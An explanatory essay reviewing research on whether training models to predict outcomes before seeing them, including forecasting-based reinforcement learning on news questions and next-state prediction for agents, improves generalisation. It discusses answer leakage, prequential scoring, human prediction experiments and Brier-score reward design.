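# Does training a model to predict outcomes before it sees them help it handle new situations?

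## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some researchers hold that training a machine-learning model to predict outcomes before it sees them helps it handle situations unlike those in its training data. In this method, the model makes a prediction when neither its input nor its earlier training reveals the result, and the result is then used to correct the model. In hindsight training, the model sees the result first and learns to explain it or use it.

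*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that books flights by operating a website. Programs of this kind, called agents, usually learn by copying recordings of an expert's successful bookings. These recordings rarely show the page that appears after someone enters an impossible date. Zhang and colleagues let the agent try other entries and save the pages the site returns. The agent then trains to predict each returned page, including error messages, from the previous page and the action taken. They expect this training to make the agent depend less on the expert's exact steps and perform better when it strays from them.

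Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described the general idea as "you predict and then you see what happens" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. The outcome provides the ground truth. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a post on the blog Metal Ivy, presents a far broader version of the idea. Its author trains language models on questions about future events and expects them to gain a better world model, an internal representation of the current state of things and how they change that is useful beyond the training task. The author thinks such models would give better advice on both large and small decisions. Evidence that an agent recovers from a mistyped date would support Zhang and colleagues' claim, but would be very weak support for the claim about better advice.

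Both versions of the claim are about how training changes the model. An agent can also work through the likely consequences before each click, but that is planning, which can succeed or fail for different reasons. After training, the flight-booking agent acts without planning.

### How a model learns

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In each step of training, the network turns an input into an output, a loss function measures the gap between that output and the right answer as a single number, and gradient descent slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made that number smaller. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gave that token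 a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave 10%.

Pretraining runs this cycle over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set that developers choose for a particular purpose. In imitation learning, that set consists of expert demonstrations. The input is a situation, such as a web page, and the model learns to give high probability to what the expert did there. This method is weak in unfamiliar situations because the demonstrations don't show the consequences of other actions. One unusual click can take the model to a page no expert visited, where its errors compound.

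Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The model tries something, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many of the experiments on prediction use a variant named GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to the same prompt and scores them against each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

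If one answer out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The good answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a problem that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to address in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*. People who train forecasters often subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, because rewards within a group of forecasts can be very close and dividing by a tiny number makes training unstable.

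### Where the outcome can get in

On this description, nearly every neural network predicts before it learns the answer. An image classifier outputs "cat" before the label enters the loss. Patel raised this objection with Sutton, asking whether next-token prediction amounted to a guess about what comes next followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should output, not how the world responds to what the model does. His reply concerns what the model predicts and does not answer the objection about order. If ordinary training already puts the guess before the correction, the order alone cannot produce any special benefit.

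The claim says something distinct from a claim about ordinary training only if the outcome stays out of the input, the weights, and the reasoning that the model learns to write before it answers. Ordinary training often lets the outcome into these places, which researchers call leakage.

The answer can easily leak into a model's input by accident. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turn news articles into questions, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A language model writes each question from an article that contains the answer, and hints slip into the wording. A different model finds and rewrites these hints, and a final check discards any question that still contains the answer. Background articles can also leak the answer. Search engines filter by date unreliably because publishers update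 old pages, so Chandak and colleagues use fixed monthly archives and stop one month before the event resolves.

Knowledge of outcomes is harder to remove from a model's weights. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2022 football World Cup. A model asked today to forecast the winner names Argentina with near-certainty, because its training text includes reports written after the final. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not help much. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still forecast better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on questions that resolved afterwards, even when their written reasoning mentioned nothing later than the stated date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It trains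 only on events that resolve after the model's pretraining data ends, and a separate model with fixed weights looks up the results. This protection weakens if a model trains on the same questions twice, because its weights already contain information about the outcomes from the first pass.

Leakage through the reasoning is the least obvious of the three, and hindsight training mostly happens this way. Many datasets contain questions and correct answers but no reasoning, so developers show a model both, ask it to write the missing steps, and fine-tune a student model on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch in terms of probability. The reasoning R comes from P(R | Q, A), the distribution of reasoning given the question and the answer, while the student will later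 have to work from P(R | Q), the distribution given the question alone. The student still produces each word before the loss corrects it, but the words it learns to produce were written by a model that already knew the answer. Peng and colleagues argue that the student learns to reason in a confident, linear way without exploring, and that this fails worst on out-of-distribution problems, those that differ in kind from the training data.

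The researchers measure how much the writing depends on the answer by comparing the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view. In their measurements, telling the model to withhold the answer until the end hid the words that gave it away but made the dependence stronger. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer continually to avoid it.

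Some methods combine foresight and hindsight. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) proposes training one model both to extract the idea behind a known solution and to predict that idea from the problem alone. In Self-Retrospection Distillation, an agent lists likely pitfalls from the task description, and a copy of the same model that has seen the finished attempt corrects the list. In both methods, the learner predicts without seeing the outcome but is corrected by text written in hindsight rather than by the outcome itself, so the results bear on the claim only indirectly. Simon and colleagues rely on instructions to keep hindsight bias out of that text, which seems optimistic given what Peng and colleagues found.

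### What the model predicts

Next-token prediction is the most familiar of these training methods. On text the model hasn't seen before, it meets the definition exactly, because the later words are in neither the input nor the weights. But the writer usually knew how things turned out. A newspaper report of an election, for example, names the winner in the headline and then explains the victory, so a model that reads it from the top gets most of its practice at explaining a result it has already seen.

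In forecasting-based training, a model answers questions about real events it can't influence, and researchers score its answers against what happened, normally with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Outcomes take days or weeks to arrive, so researchers avoid the wait by using events that have already resolved but that the model doesn't know about. It is therefore very important to prevent leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model before it answers.

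In next-state prediction, a model predicts what an environment will show after a given action. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, distinguish predicting what text comes next from predicting what will happen after an action, and note that standard pretraining directly supervises only the former. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities by watching, from action-conditioned models, which learn how the environment responds. For an agent that works entirely in text, the loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text, which in this case is the page that followed the action. The data is different because it records the agent's actions and their results. This makes it closer to data from an intervention, where someone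 sets a variable from outside and observes the effect.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Zhu points out that internet text is full of people describing what they did and what happened next. A pretrained model has therefore already had some indirect practice at predicting the consequences of actions.

### What counts as a new situation

"Robust to novel situations" has at least four meanings, and a model can manage one of them while failing at the next.

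| What is new | For the booking agent | For the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Later events of the same kind | Next month's bookings on the same site | Next month's elections |
| Altered conditions | A redesigned page, or a much longer booking process | Questions built from news outlets absent from training |
| A new task | Cancelling a booking, after training only on making them | Advising on a decision, after training only on giving probabilities |
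| A new domain | Working in a computer terminal | Answering science exam questions |

Evaluating a model on events later than those in its training data is the mildest test of whether it can handle new situations. Turtel and colleagues train on predictions dated from July 2024 to the end of January 2025 and test on those dated from February 2025 onwards. One of their two test sets comes from the same question-writing procedure as the training data, so it differs from that data in little except date. Splitting the data by date guards against memorised answers, but the test events are new examples of a familiar kind, so they do not count as out-of-distribution.

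The other three rows of the table do count as new situations. For altered conditions, Zhang and colleagues' distillation work trains on programming problems in which the program reads typed input, and tests on problems that ask for a function instead. It also includes a search benchmark that requires at least ten times as many tool calls. Zhu separates the environment from the task, which is useful because either can change alone. An agent may be asked for the first time to clean a kitchen it knows well, or it may know how to clean but be placed in a kitchen it has never seen. The largest change is to a new domain. Chandak and colleagues train their model on world events, then check its calibration (how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right) on benchmarks that involve no forecasting.

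The training procedure doesn't guarantee that success in one row of the table carries over to the rows below it. In the interview, Sutton said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a model was trained on. If some solutions generalise well and others badly, he sees nothing in the algorithm that favours the better ones.

### Comparisons that would test it

We can learn little about why a model improved by comparing it before and after training. Suppose the booking agent completes more tasks after practising predicting pages. Che and colleagues point out that this gain combines the effect of learning from the correct pages with the effects any extra training would have. The extra training might, for instance, just have improved the form of the agent's commands. To separate these effects, we need a second model that differs from the first in only one respect.

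The most direct test is to train two copies of a model on the same events for the same number of steps. The first writes its reasoning and answer before the outcome is available, and the second reads the outcome and learns from an explanation of it. It is hard to keep everything else equal, because the first copy will often learn by reinforcement from its own attempts while the second imitates finished text. An effect of these different training methods could easily be mistaken for an effect of predicting before seeing the outcome.

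Researchers can also keep the prediction task but make the outcomes false. Che and colleagues substitute real observations from other steps or replace the reward with a coin flip. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes controls that use random text or shuffled pairs of actions and observations. If an agent improves just as much when trained on false outcomes, the improvement cannot come from knowledge of its environment.

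If training on forecasting helps a model handle new situations, the reward could be the reason. Rewarding honest probabilities might teach a model to state its confidence sensibly on any material, whether or not it concerns the future. Chandak and colleagues score stated probabilities with a reward equivalent to one that earlier researchers applied to short-answer questions outside forecasting, so this explanation can be tested. One model would train on future events and another on general-knowledge questions, both under the same reward, and both would then face a kind of question that neither had practised.

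Finally, each of these comparisons needs scores from both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a standard agent completes 60% of familiar tasks and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while an agent trained to predict first completes 70% and 40%. The second agent does better in new situations, but it leads by the same ten points in familiar ones. If it had scored 62% and 45% instead, there would be a much stronger case that predicting first helps with novelty in particular.

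## Arguments that predicting first should help

Statisticians, philosophers of science and psychologists all have reasons to value predictions made before the result is known. Most of these reasons concern how much to trust a model that has predicted well. Whether making predictions improves the model is a separate question, and it is easy to mistake a good argument about trust for one about training.

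### Scoring predictions made in advance

The statistician Philip Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging a statistical method by turning it into a forecaster. The method receives observations one at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every possible value using only the earlier observations, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the value that then appears. Dawid named this approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The usual score is the code length, measured in bits:

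code length = −Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A value counts as one bit if the forecaster gave it a probability of 1/2, two bits if the probability was 1/4, and zero bits if the forecaster was certain of it. The name comes from data compression, where a sender and a receiver who run the same forecaster can transmit the data in about this many bits.

Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in a row. One learner assumes that every toss has the same unknown probability of heads and estimates it with Laplace's rule, which is (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). It gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, 2/3 on the second, and so on up to 8/9 on the eighth. The product of these probabilities is 1/9, so the code length for the eight tosses is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Another learner assumes that each toss has its own unrelated probability of heads. It can't use earlier tosses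 to estimate the next probability, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2 every time, and its code length is 8 bits.

If both learners instead see all eight tosses before choosing their parameters, each sets every probability of heads to 1 and fits the data perfectly. The difference that showed up in their advance predictions is no longer visible. The learner with eight parameters has overfitted, meaning that it is flexible enough to match even the accidents in its data and so has learned nothing that helps with the next toss. As Dawid explains in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the prequential score penalises both too much flexibility and too little, without a separate correction.

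A statistician who already has all eight tosses can get the same score of 3.2 bits by averaging the probability of eight heads over every possible value θ of the coin's bias, which gives ∫θ⁸dθ = 1/9. The score is fair because no toss helps to set its own probability. A careful calculation can ensure that after the fact, so chronological order matters less here than it seems to. In a tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid recommends predicting each observation from the ones before it, even for data with no natural order. He prefers this to cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, because cross-validation lets two observations each contribute to the other's forecast.

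If someone swaps the coin before the ninth toss, neither code length contains any information about the new coin, because both are sums over tosses of the old one. If the new coin always lands tails, the learner using Laplace's rule does worse on the next toss. It gives heads a probability of 9/10, so it loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when the coin lands tails, while the learner with separate parameters loses only one bit. In his slides, Dawid states the underlying assumption that past predictive performance is a guide to future predictive performance. A short code length is therefore good evidence that a learner will predict more data of the same kind well, but weak evidence that it will predict out-of-distribution data well.

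The score also doesn't depend on how the forecaster works. Dawid and Vovk argue in *Prequential probability* that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. This is sensible for comparing weather forecasters, but it means that a model that has learned the true rule and one that relies on a shortcut get the same score if their forecasts agree. Some models do predict very accurately without learning the true rule.

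### From scoring a model to training it

Language models already use the code length as a training loss. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that next-token loss, added up over a sequence, is exactly the prequential code length. They apply this to models that learn from examples in a prompt. The weights stay fixed while the model reads, so what it learns from the examples is held only in its temporary internal activity. Training on many small datasets favours weights that let the model pick up each dataset's rule after a few examples. Simple rules take fewer examples to pick up, so the training indirectly favours simple explanations.

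Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training the same network with the same loss in two ways. In one, the network read a set of examples and answered a question about a new input. In the other, the question was about an input already in the prompt along with its answer. To stop the network from just copying that answer, the researchers made it compress the examples into a short list of numbers before it handled the question. The tasks were fitting linear relationships, fitting sums of sine waves, and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight-digit codes.

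On new datasets with few examples, the model trained to predict unseen answers did better in all three tasks, with a larger lead on the harder ones. With many examples, the two models did equally well. When the models had to express their answers as polynomials, the one trained on answers it could already see fitted needlessly complicated curves to the noise in a set of 15 points.

This experiment comes close to a direct test of the claim, because the two versions differ only in whether the answer is available before the model predicts it. Predicting first did help, but the advantage was in learning from small samples, and the test datasets were new examples from the same families as the training datasets. Elmoznino and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a short code length on an unfamiliar kind of task. When they gave Mastermind to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, it did worse than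 a baseline that based its predictions only on how often each answer had occurred so far. We can't conclude much about current models from one older model's failure at one game, but the failure does show that extensive training on next-token prediction doesn't automatically produce a good general learner.

A more ambitious argument is that prediction can force a model to learn things that nobody needed to know to produce the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then write the clues. A reader who wants to predict the murderer has to reason from the clues, which the author never had to do.

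Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this situation. A program generated sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of eight, using a table that gave the probability of each symbol following any other. The model saw only part of the table. To predict the sequence well, it had to use that part and estimate the rest from the symbols so far. The model learned to do this estimation, even though the program that generated the sequences did none. The researchers estimated how much structure each model had absorbed by adding up its loss on every batch of data just before it trained on that batch, then subtracting the loss the finished model would have on the same data. Models absorbed more structure when part of the table was missing than when it was all visible or all hidden.

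If harder predictions teach more, putting the outcome last may sometimes be a mistake. Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of chess games. Some models read the moves and then predicted the final position, which is simple to calculate from the moves. Others read the final position and then predicted the moves that led to it. Games in this second order were harder to predict, but by the same measure the models learned more from them. After further training on chess puzzles, both groups were equally accurate. The models that had read the final position first were clearly more accurate at estimating how far ahead one side was, a task less like the original training.

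These models saw how each game ended before predicting anything about it, and they did better on the less familiar task. They still had to predict every move before seeing it, so the result supports prediction but counts against always putting the final outcome last. But both test tasks start from a board position, as the more successful format did, so those models may just have had more practice at reading positions. Finzi and colleagues also warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a new task.

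### Prediction and accommodation in science

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question, which is whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicts than from facts it accommodates. A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if the author didn't use it. Ronald Giere held that only predicted facts can support a theory, while John Maynard Keynes saw no difference in the support the two provide. Many philosophers hold an intermediate position called weak predictivism. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who fits her theory to results she already has and then passes them off as predictions. Most of us would feel that she had cheated, and a natural explanation is that prediction provides more support than accommodation.

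Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to explain the difference between predicting data and accommodating it, which means fitting a theory to data already seen. A researcher with ten noisy measurements can always find a curve that passes through all of them, but that curve will usually predict the eleventh badly. If the researcher instead fits a curve to seven measurements and it correctly predicts the other three, we have some evidence that it captures more than noise. On this account, accommodation is a poor method only when the researcher does nothing to guard against overfitting.

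Suppose, for illustration, that half of all theories come from careful researchers who limit complexity, and the rest are overfitted. Careful theories pass a test on new data 80% of the time, and overfitted ones pass 20% of the time. After a theory passes, the probability that it came from a careful researcher rises from 50% to 80%. The successful prediction is evidence about how the researcher built the theory, but it did not improve the theory.

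The main reply is that the argument depends on comparisons between probabilities like these, and we lack good reason to accept all of those comparisons. If overfitted theories also passed 80% of the time, perhaps because the new measurements closely resembled the old ones, a pass would leave the probability at 50%. The argument also gives prediction much less of an advantage over accommodation once we know that a researcher guarded against overfitting.

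Developers of neural networks usually know how they trained the model, can limit its complexity, and can measure overfitting on data they kept aside. Hitchcock and Sober's argument gives them a good reason to test a model on outcomes it hasn't seen, but not to expect that a model trained by predicting first will do better than one trained on the same data with equally good protection against overfitting.

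Another worry about accommodation applies more directly to training. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that someone who already knows the answer may fudge a theory until it gives that answer. Peng and colleagues studied reasoning that language models write with the answer in view, which carries the same risk. Hiding the outcome from the model that writes the reasoning removes this problem, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning is good, since a model can reach a correct prediction by luck.

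### People who predict before seeing the answer

Teachers often ask students to predict the result of an experiment before they run it. The closest human parallel to training a model to predict first is a pair of experiments by Brod and colleagues (2018). In the first, which used geography questions, some participants predicted each answer before seeing it, while others saw the answer and then said what they would have predicted. Unexpected answers made participants' pupils widen, a sign of surprise and attention, only when they had predicted first. The more a participant's pupils widened after a wrong prediction, the more likely that participant was to get the answer right later. In the second experiment, which used football results, predicting first improved memory, particularly for results that participants had predicted wrongly.

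Besides surprise, another proposed mechanism is that making a prediction activates related knowledge, which gives the correct answer something to attach to in memory. Cyr and Anderson (2018) asked English speakers to guess the meanings of Spanish words that look like English ones. "Carrera" resembles "career" and means a university degree, so the natural wrong guess is close to the right meaning. "Carpeta" resembles "carpet" but means a folder. Compared with seeing the translation straight away, guessing first helped people remember words like "carrera" but not words like "carpeta". Zawadzka and Hanczakowski (2018) tested memory with a different cue from the one people had originally seen, and found that guesses far from the right meaning helped as much as close ones. Activated knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that guessing made people pay more attention to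 the answer.

To benefit from predicting, learners need to know enough about the subject to commit to an answer with some confidence, because a wild guess leaves little room for surprise. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that, on a retest five minutes later, people were more likely to correct errors they had made confidently than errors they had been unsure about. But everyone in that study predicted first, so it can't show that predicting caused the improvement. When people guess at unfamiliar material, the correct answer also needs to follow soon afterwards. Even then, predicting doesn't always improve memory. Brod and Breitwieser (2019) asked some participants to predict facts such as how many birds out of ten migrate, and asked others to think of an example, such as a wild goose. Predicting made people more curious, but the two groups remembered the facts equally well.

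All of these experiments measured memory for answers participants had already seen, but the claim about machines concerns new situations. Two studies were designed to test something closer to that. In *Causal Representation in Foresight*, Munnich, Weinberger and Hoffmann (2016) had participants read about five psychology studies, each comparing two groups. For each study, participants in the foresight condition saw one group's average score, estimated the other's, suggested causes for the difference, and then saw the real figure. Those in the hindsight condition saw both averages at the start and imagined what they would have estimated. A week later, half the participants in each condition recalled the averages they had learned, and the other half estimated averages for new studies.

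A follow-up by Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, used a similar design to test whether people would make better estimates, or think of more alternative causes, when they saw new studies a week later. Both publications are one-page abstracts that describe how the researchers measured transfer but give no results. The design is a good way to test the claim in people, but the abstracts provide no evidence for or against it.

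Even a clear benefit in people might not carry over to neural networks. A person can read an answer without first forming an expectation, and may then pay little attention to it. A network trained by gradient descent always produces an output before the loss corrects it. Brod and colleagues compared people who had formed an expectation with people who hadn't, and ordinary network training has no equivalent of the second group. The correction also grows with the error. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient on the correct answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability the network gave that answer, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as that probability falls from 90% to 10%.

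Even if attention and surprise play no role, hiding the outcome from a network should help because it stops the network from copying the answer. If the answer is in the input, the network can copy it and give it a probability of 99%. The error that drives learning is then only 0.01, so the network learns almost nothing about how the earlier facts led to the answer. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore had to stop their network from copying before they could make a fair comparison.

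### Learning for a changing future

None of these arguments solves the problem of the swapped coin. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) argues that handling a changing future is a different problem from fitting past data, and that machine learning has mostly worked on the second. It calls the usual approach retrospective because that approach assumes future examples will come from the same source as past ones. It lists four abilities that learning for the future requires: remembering what will be useful later, having built-in assumptions that favour solutions likely to carry over, seeking out information for future decisions, and estimating the effects of one's own actions. The last two require a learner that can act, so a model that only forecasts events it can't influence gets little direct practice at either.

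In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) formalize part of this argument. An ordinary learner uses past data to choose one predictor, while a prospective learner chooses one for each future moment, aiming for the lowest average loss over everything still to come. Suppose a coin lands heads 20% of the time on odd tosses and 80% on even ones. Half of all tosses are heads, so a learner that ignores time is wrong half the time, however much data it has. A learner that predicts tails on odd tosses and heads on even ones is wrong 20% of the time, which is the lowest possible error. De Silva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data changes, giving a standard learner the time as an extra input is enough to reduce its error to the lowest achievable level.

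The alternating coin is predictable because the change follows a pattern that the past tosses reveal. If the coin were instead swapped only once, between the eighth and ninth tosses, no method could predict the swap from the first eight tosses, because they contain no information about it. Other changes are predictable only a short time ahead. De Silva and colleagues consider a process with two states that, at each step, stays in its current state 10% of the time and otherwise switches. The best possible forecast is wrong 10% of the time one step ahead, 18% of the time two steps ahead, and about 45% of the time ten steps ahead. Further ahead, the error rate approaches 50%, the same as random guessing.

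Knowing the time also helps only if the learner represents it suitably. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) gave small neural networks the time as either a set of waves or a set of powers (t, t², t³ and so on). The network with waves did best on a task whose correct answers reversed every ten steps. The network with powers failed on that task but did best on one that drifted steadily in one direction. Predicting before seeing the answer did not remove the need for someone to supply the right assumption about how the world changes.

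Bai and colleagues also compared two ways of training a network on the reversing task. A network that could revisit stored examples approached the lowest possible error after about 250 of them. A network that saw each example once, in order, and updated after each one needed nearly ten times as many. The second network is closer to a learner that predicts, sees what happens and moves on, but it learned much more slowly here because it could use each outcome for only one correction.

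## Training language models on questions about future events

Language models can be trained to forecast real events, with rewards based on how the events turn out. Models trained this way forecast later events better than they did before. There is much less evidence that they improve at anything else, and most of that evidence concerns calibration.

### Turning news into questions

Researchers used to take most of their training questions from prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. Chandak and colleagues see three problems with this source. People write the questions by hand, so there are too few of them. The topics are skewed toward American politics. Most questions also have a yes or no answer, so a model that reasons badly is still right about half the time, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the bad reasoning. An open-ended question, such as who will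 become prime minister of Ukraine, is much harder to answer correctly by luck.

The researchers therefore built a dataset, OpenForesight, from 248,321 English-language news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions per article, each with a short answer, for a total of about 745,000. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. It then picked the best remaining question from each article, which left 157,260. More than 40% of these questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions had prohibited this. Rewriting or rejecting questions dealt with about 90% of these cases, and a text search removed the rest. The researchers also dropped questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024, which left 52,183. Almost 45% of the answers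 are names of people and another 20% are places.

Chandak and colleagues used these questions to train Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion weights, using GRPO to compare eight attempts at each question. They included in the prompt up to five extracts from news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolved. Even with that gap, adding extracts raised the accuracy of the models they tried by 9% to 18%.

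To see how much leaks matter, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, and its forecasts got worse. Its forecasts improved when they trained it on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more with 10,000 fully filtered questions. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work, also reports that training directly on the unfiltered questions lowers performance. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the model learned to look for the answer in the prompt, which earns a high reward when the answer is often there but fails on real forecasting questions.

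This experiment is the closest of the forecasting experiments to a controlled test of hiding the outcome, and it is good evidence for keeping the answer out of the prompt. It doesn't show whether predicting works better than hindsight training, because the researchers didn't train a second copy of the model to read each outcome and explain it.

Some outcomes may also have been in Qwen3's original training data. Alibaba hasn't said when that data ends. When asked, the model usually gives October 2023 or June 2024, and some of the training questions resolved between those dates, in early 2024. The researchers also made five passes over the questions, so at most the first pass meets the strict definition of prediction before the outcome.

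Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on the questions in order of resolution date and in random order. With random order, the model often learns about later events before it forecasts earlier ones, which the prequential approach doesn't allow. If learning about events in sequence were important, the model should have done worse when the questions were shuffled. But both versions hid each question's own outcome, so this comparison doesn't test whether hiding it helps.

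### Scoring the forecasts

The model gives a short answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues score the pair with an adapted Brier score:

score = 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right

score = −q² if the answer is wrong

An answer given with certainty scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an answer given a probability of zero scores 0 either way. If the model states a probability q for an answer whose true chance of being right is p, its average score is 2pq − q². This average is highest, at p², when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its honest probability.

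On hard questions, p² is tiny. Suppose the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right:

| Response | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown", stated at 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| A guess stated at 5%, Brier score alone | 0.0975 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| A guess stated at 5%, with a point added for accuracy | 1.0975 | −0.0025 | 0.0525 |

With the Brier score alone, a guess with an honest probability scores only 0.0025 more on average than "Unknown". If the model overstates its chances and says 15%, the guess averages −0.0075, which is worse than not guessing. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of samples. Answering "Unknown" also slows learning, because a model that doesn't guess can't find out which guesses are right.

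Chandak and colleagues solved this by adding one point for every right answer. The average reward for a 5% guess became 21 times as large, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The added point doesn't depend on the stated probability q, so stating the honest probability still gives the highest average reward. On the validation questions, which the researchers used to choose between designs, the combined reward produced more accurate answers than the Brier score alone and equally good Brier scores. Rewarding accuracy alone pushed the Brier score below zero, which is worse than the score for stating a probability of zero every time.

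The added point also strengthens the training signal from rare successes. If each of eight attempts has a 5% chance of being right, at least one is right about a third of the time. When exactly one is right and each has a stated confidence of 5%, the right answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's mean) is 0.0875 with the Brier score alone and 0.9625 with the added point. Also dividing by the group's standard deviation would raise both figures to about 2.65, so that might seem to solve the same problem without a new reward.

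But *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the probabilities. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. A small difference between two forecasts changes their Brier scores four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. This larger effect offsets the event being four times as likely to happen as not. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the larger effect, and by the paper's formula, training then pushes the forecasts towards 94%. The imbalance grows as the forecasts rise, so they keep moving towards certainty. In experiments that differed only in this step, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities too extreme and worsened the Brier score, but the models picked the right outcome about as often.

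### Forecasting later events

Chandak and colleagues tested the finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, and looked at the results only after they had settled the design. The questions came from Al Jazeera, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV, none of which had supplied training questions. The test therefore covers later events of the same kind under mildly different conditions, since the new outlets may write about other countries and topics.

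OpenForecaster-8B got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, although some other large models were slightly more accurate. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would rank today. The models' accuracy fell gradually from May to August, as the events got further from their training data, but the models trained to forecast stayed more accurate than their original versions throughout.

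The same training method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, by 25 percentage points. Chandak and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's poor starting performance. Unlike Qwen3, Llama had not already been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, so some of the gain may come from learning to reason before answering. It could also have learned this from questions about mathematics or history.

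Training on one question format gave little or no benefit on another. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy on new open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the adapted Brier score from −0.009 to 0.086, but did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions helped with yes/no questions but raised the adapted Brier score on open-ended questions only from −0.009 to 0.004. The results of the yes/no training are hard to interpret because the training questions covered the previous five years, and the model probably knew many of the outcomes. The final training set combined open-ended questions with 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

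### Calibration outside forecasting

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster-8B on three benchmarks that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Calibration improved on all three, which is the strongest evidence from these experiments that forecasting-based training transfers to other domains.

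The researchers claim this kind of transfer only for calibration, not for reasoning accuracy, which can stay the same while calibration improves. If a model says it is 90% sure of answers that are right half the time, it averages 0.09 on the adapted Brier score, where higher is better. If it says 50% instead, it averages 0.25 with the same accuracy. A model could therefore learn from news events to state lower confidence, and do so on science questions too, without knowing any more science. This is a much smaller benefit than a better world model, but it is still useful. For example, a developer could show "I do not know" in place of any answer the model gives a probability below 10%.

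Tests of logical consistency gave mixed results. The researchers asked the model about events up to 2028 and checked whether its probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. They measured violations by arbitrage, meaning how much a trader could profit from the contradictions, and by a second, statistical measure. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on these measures, but its detailed results show total violations falling by only 15% and 4%. The model became much more consistent about whether two events would both happen, but its violations of the basic 100% rule rose by 46% and 37% on the two measures. We would not expect that increase if the training had improved the model's general understanding of how events relate to each other.

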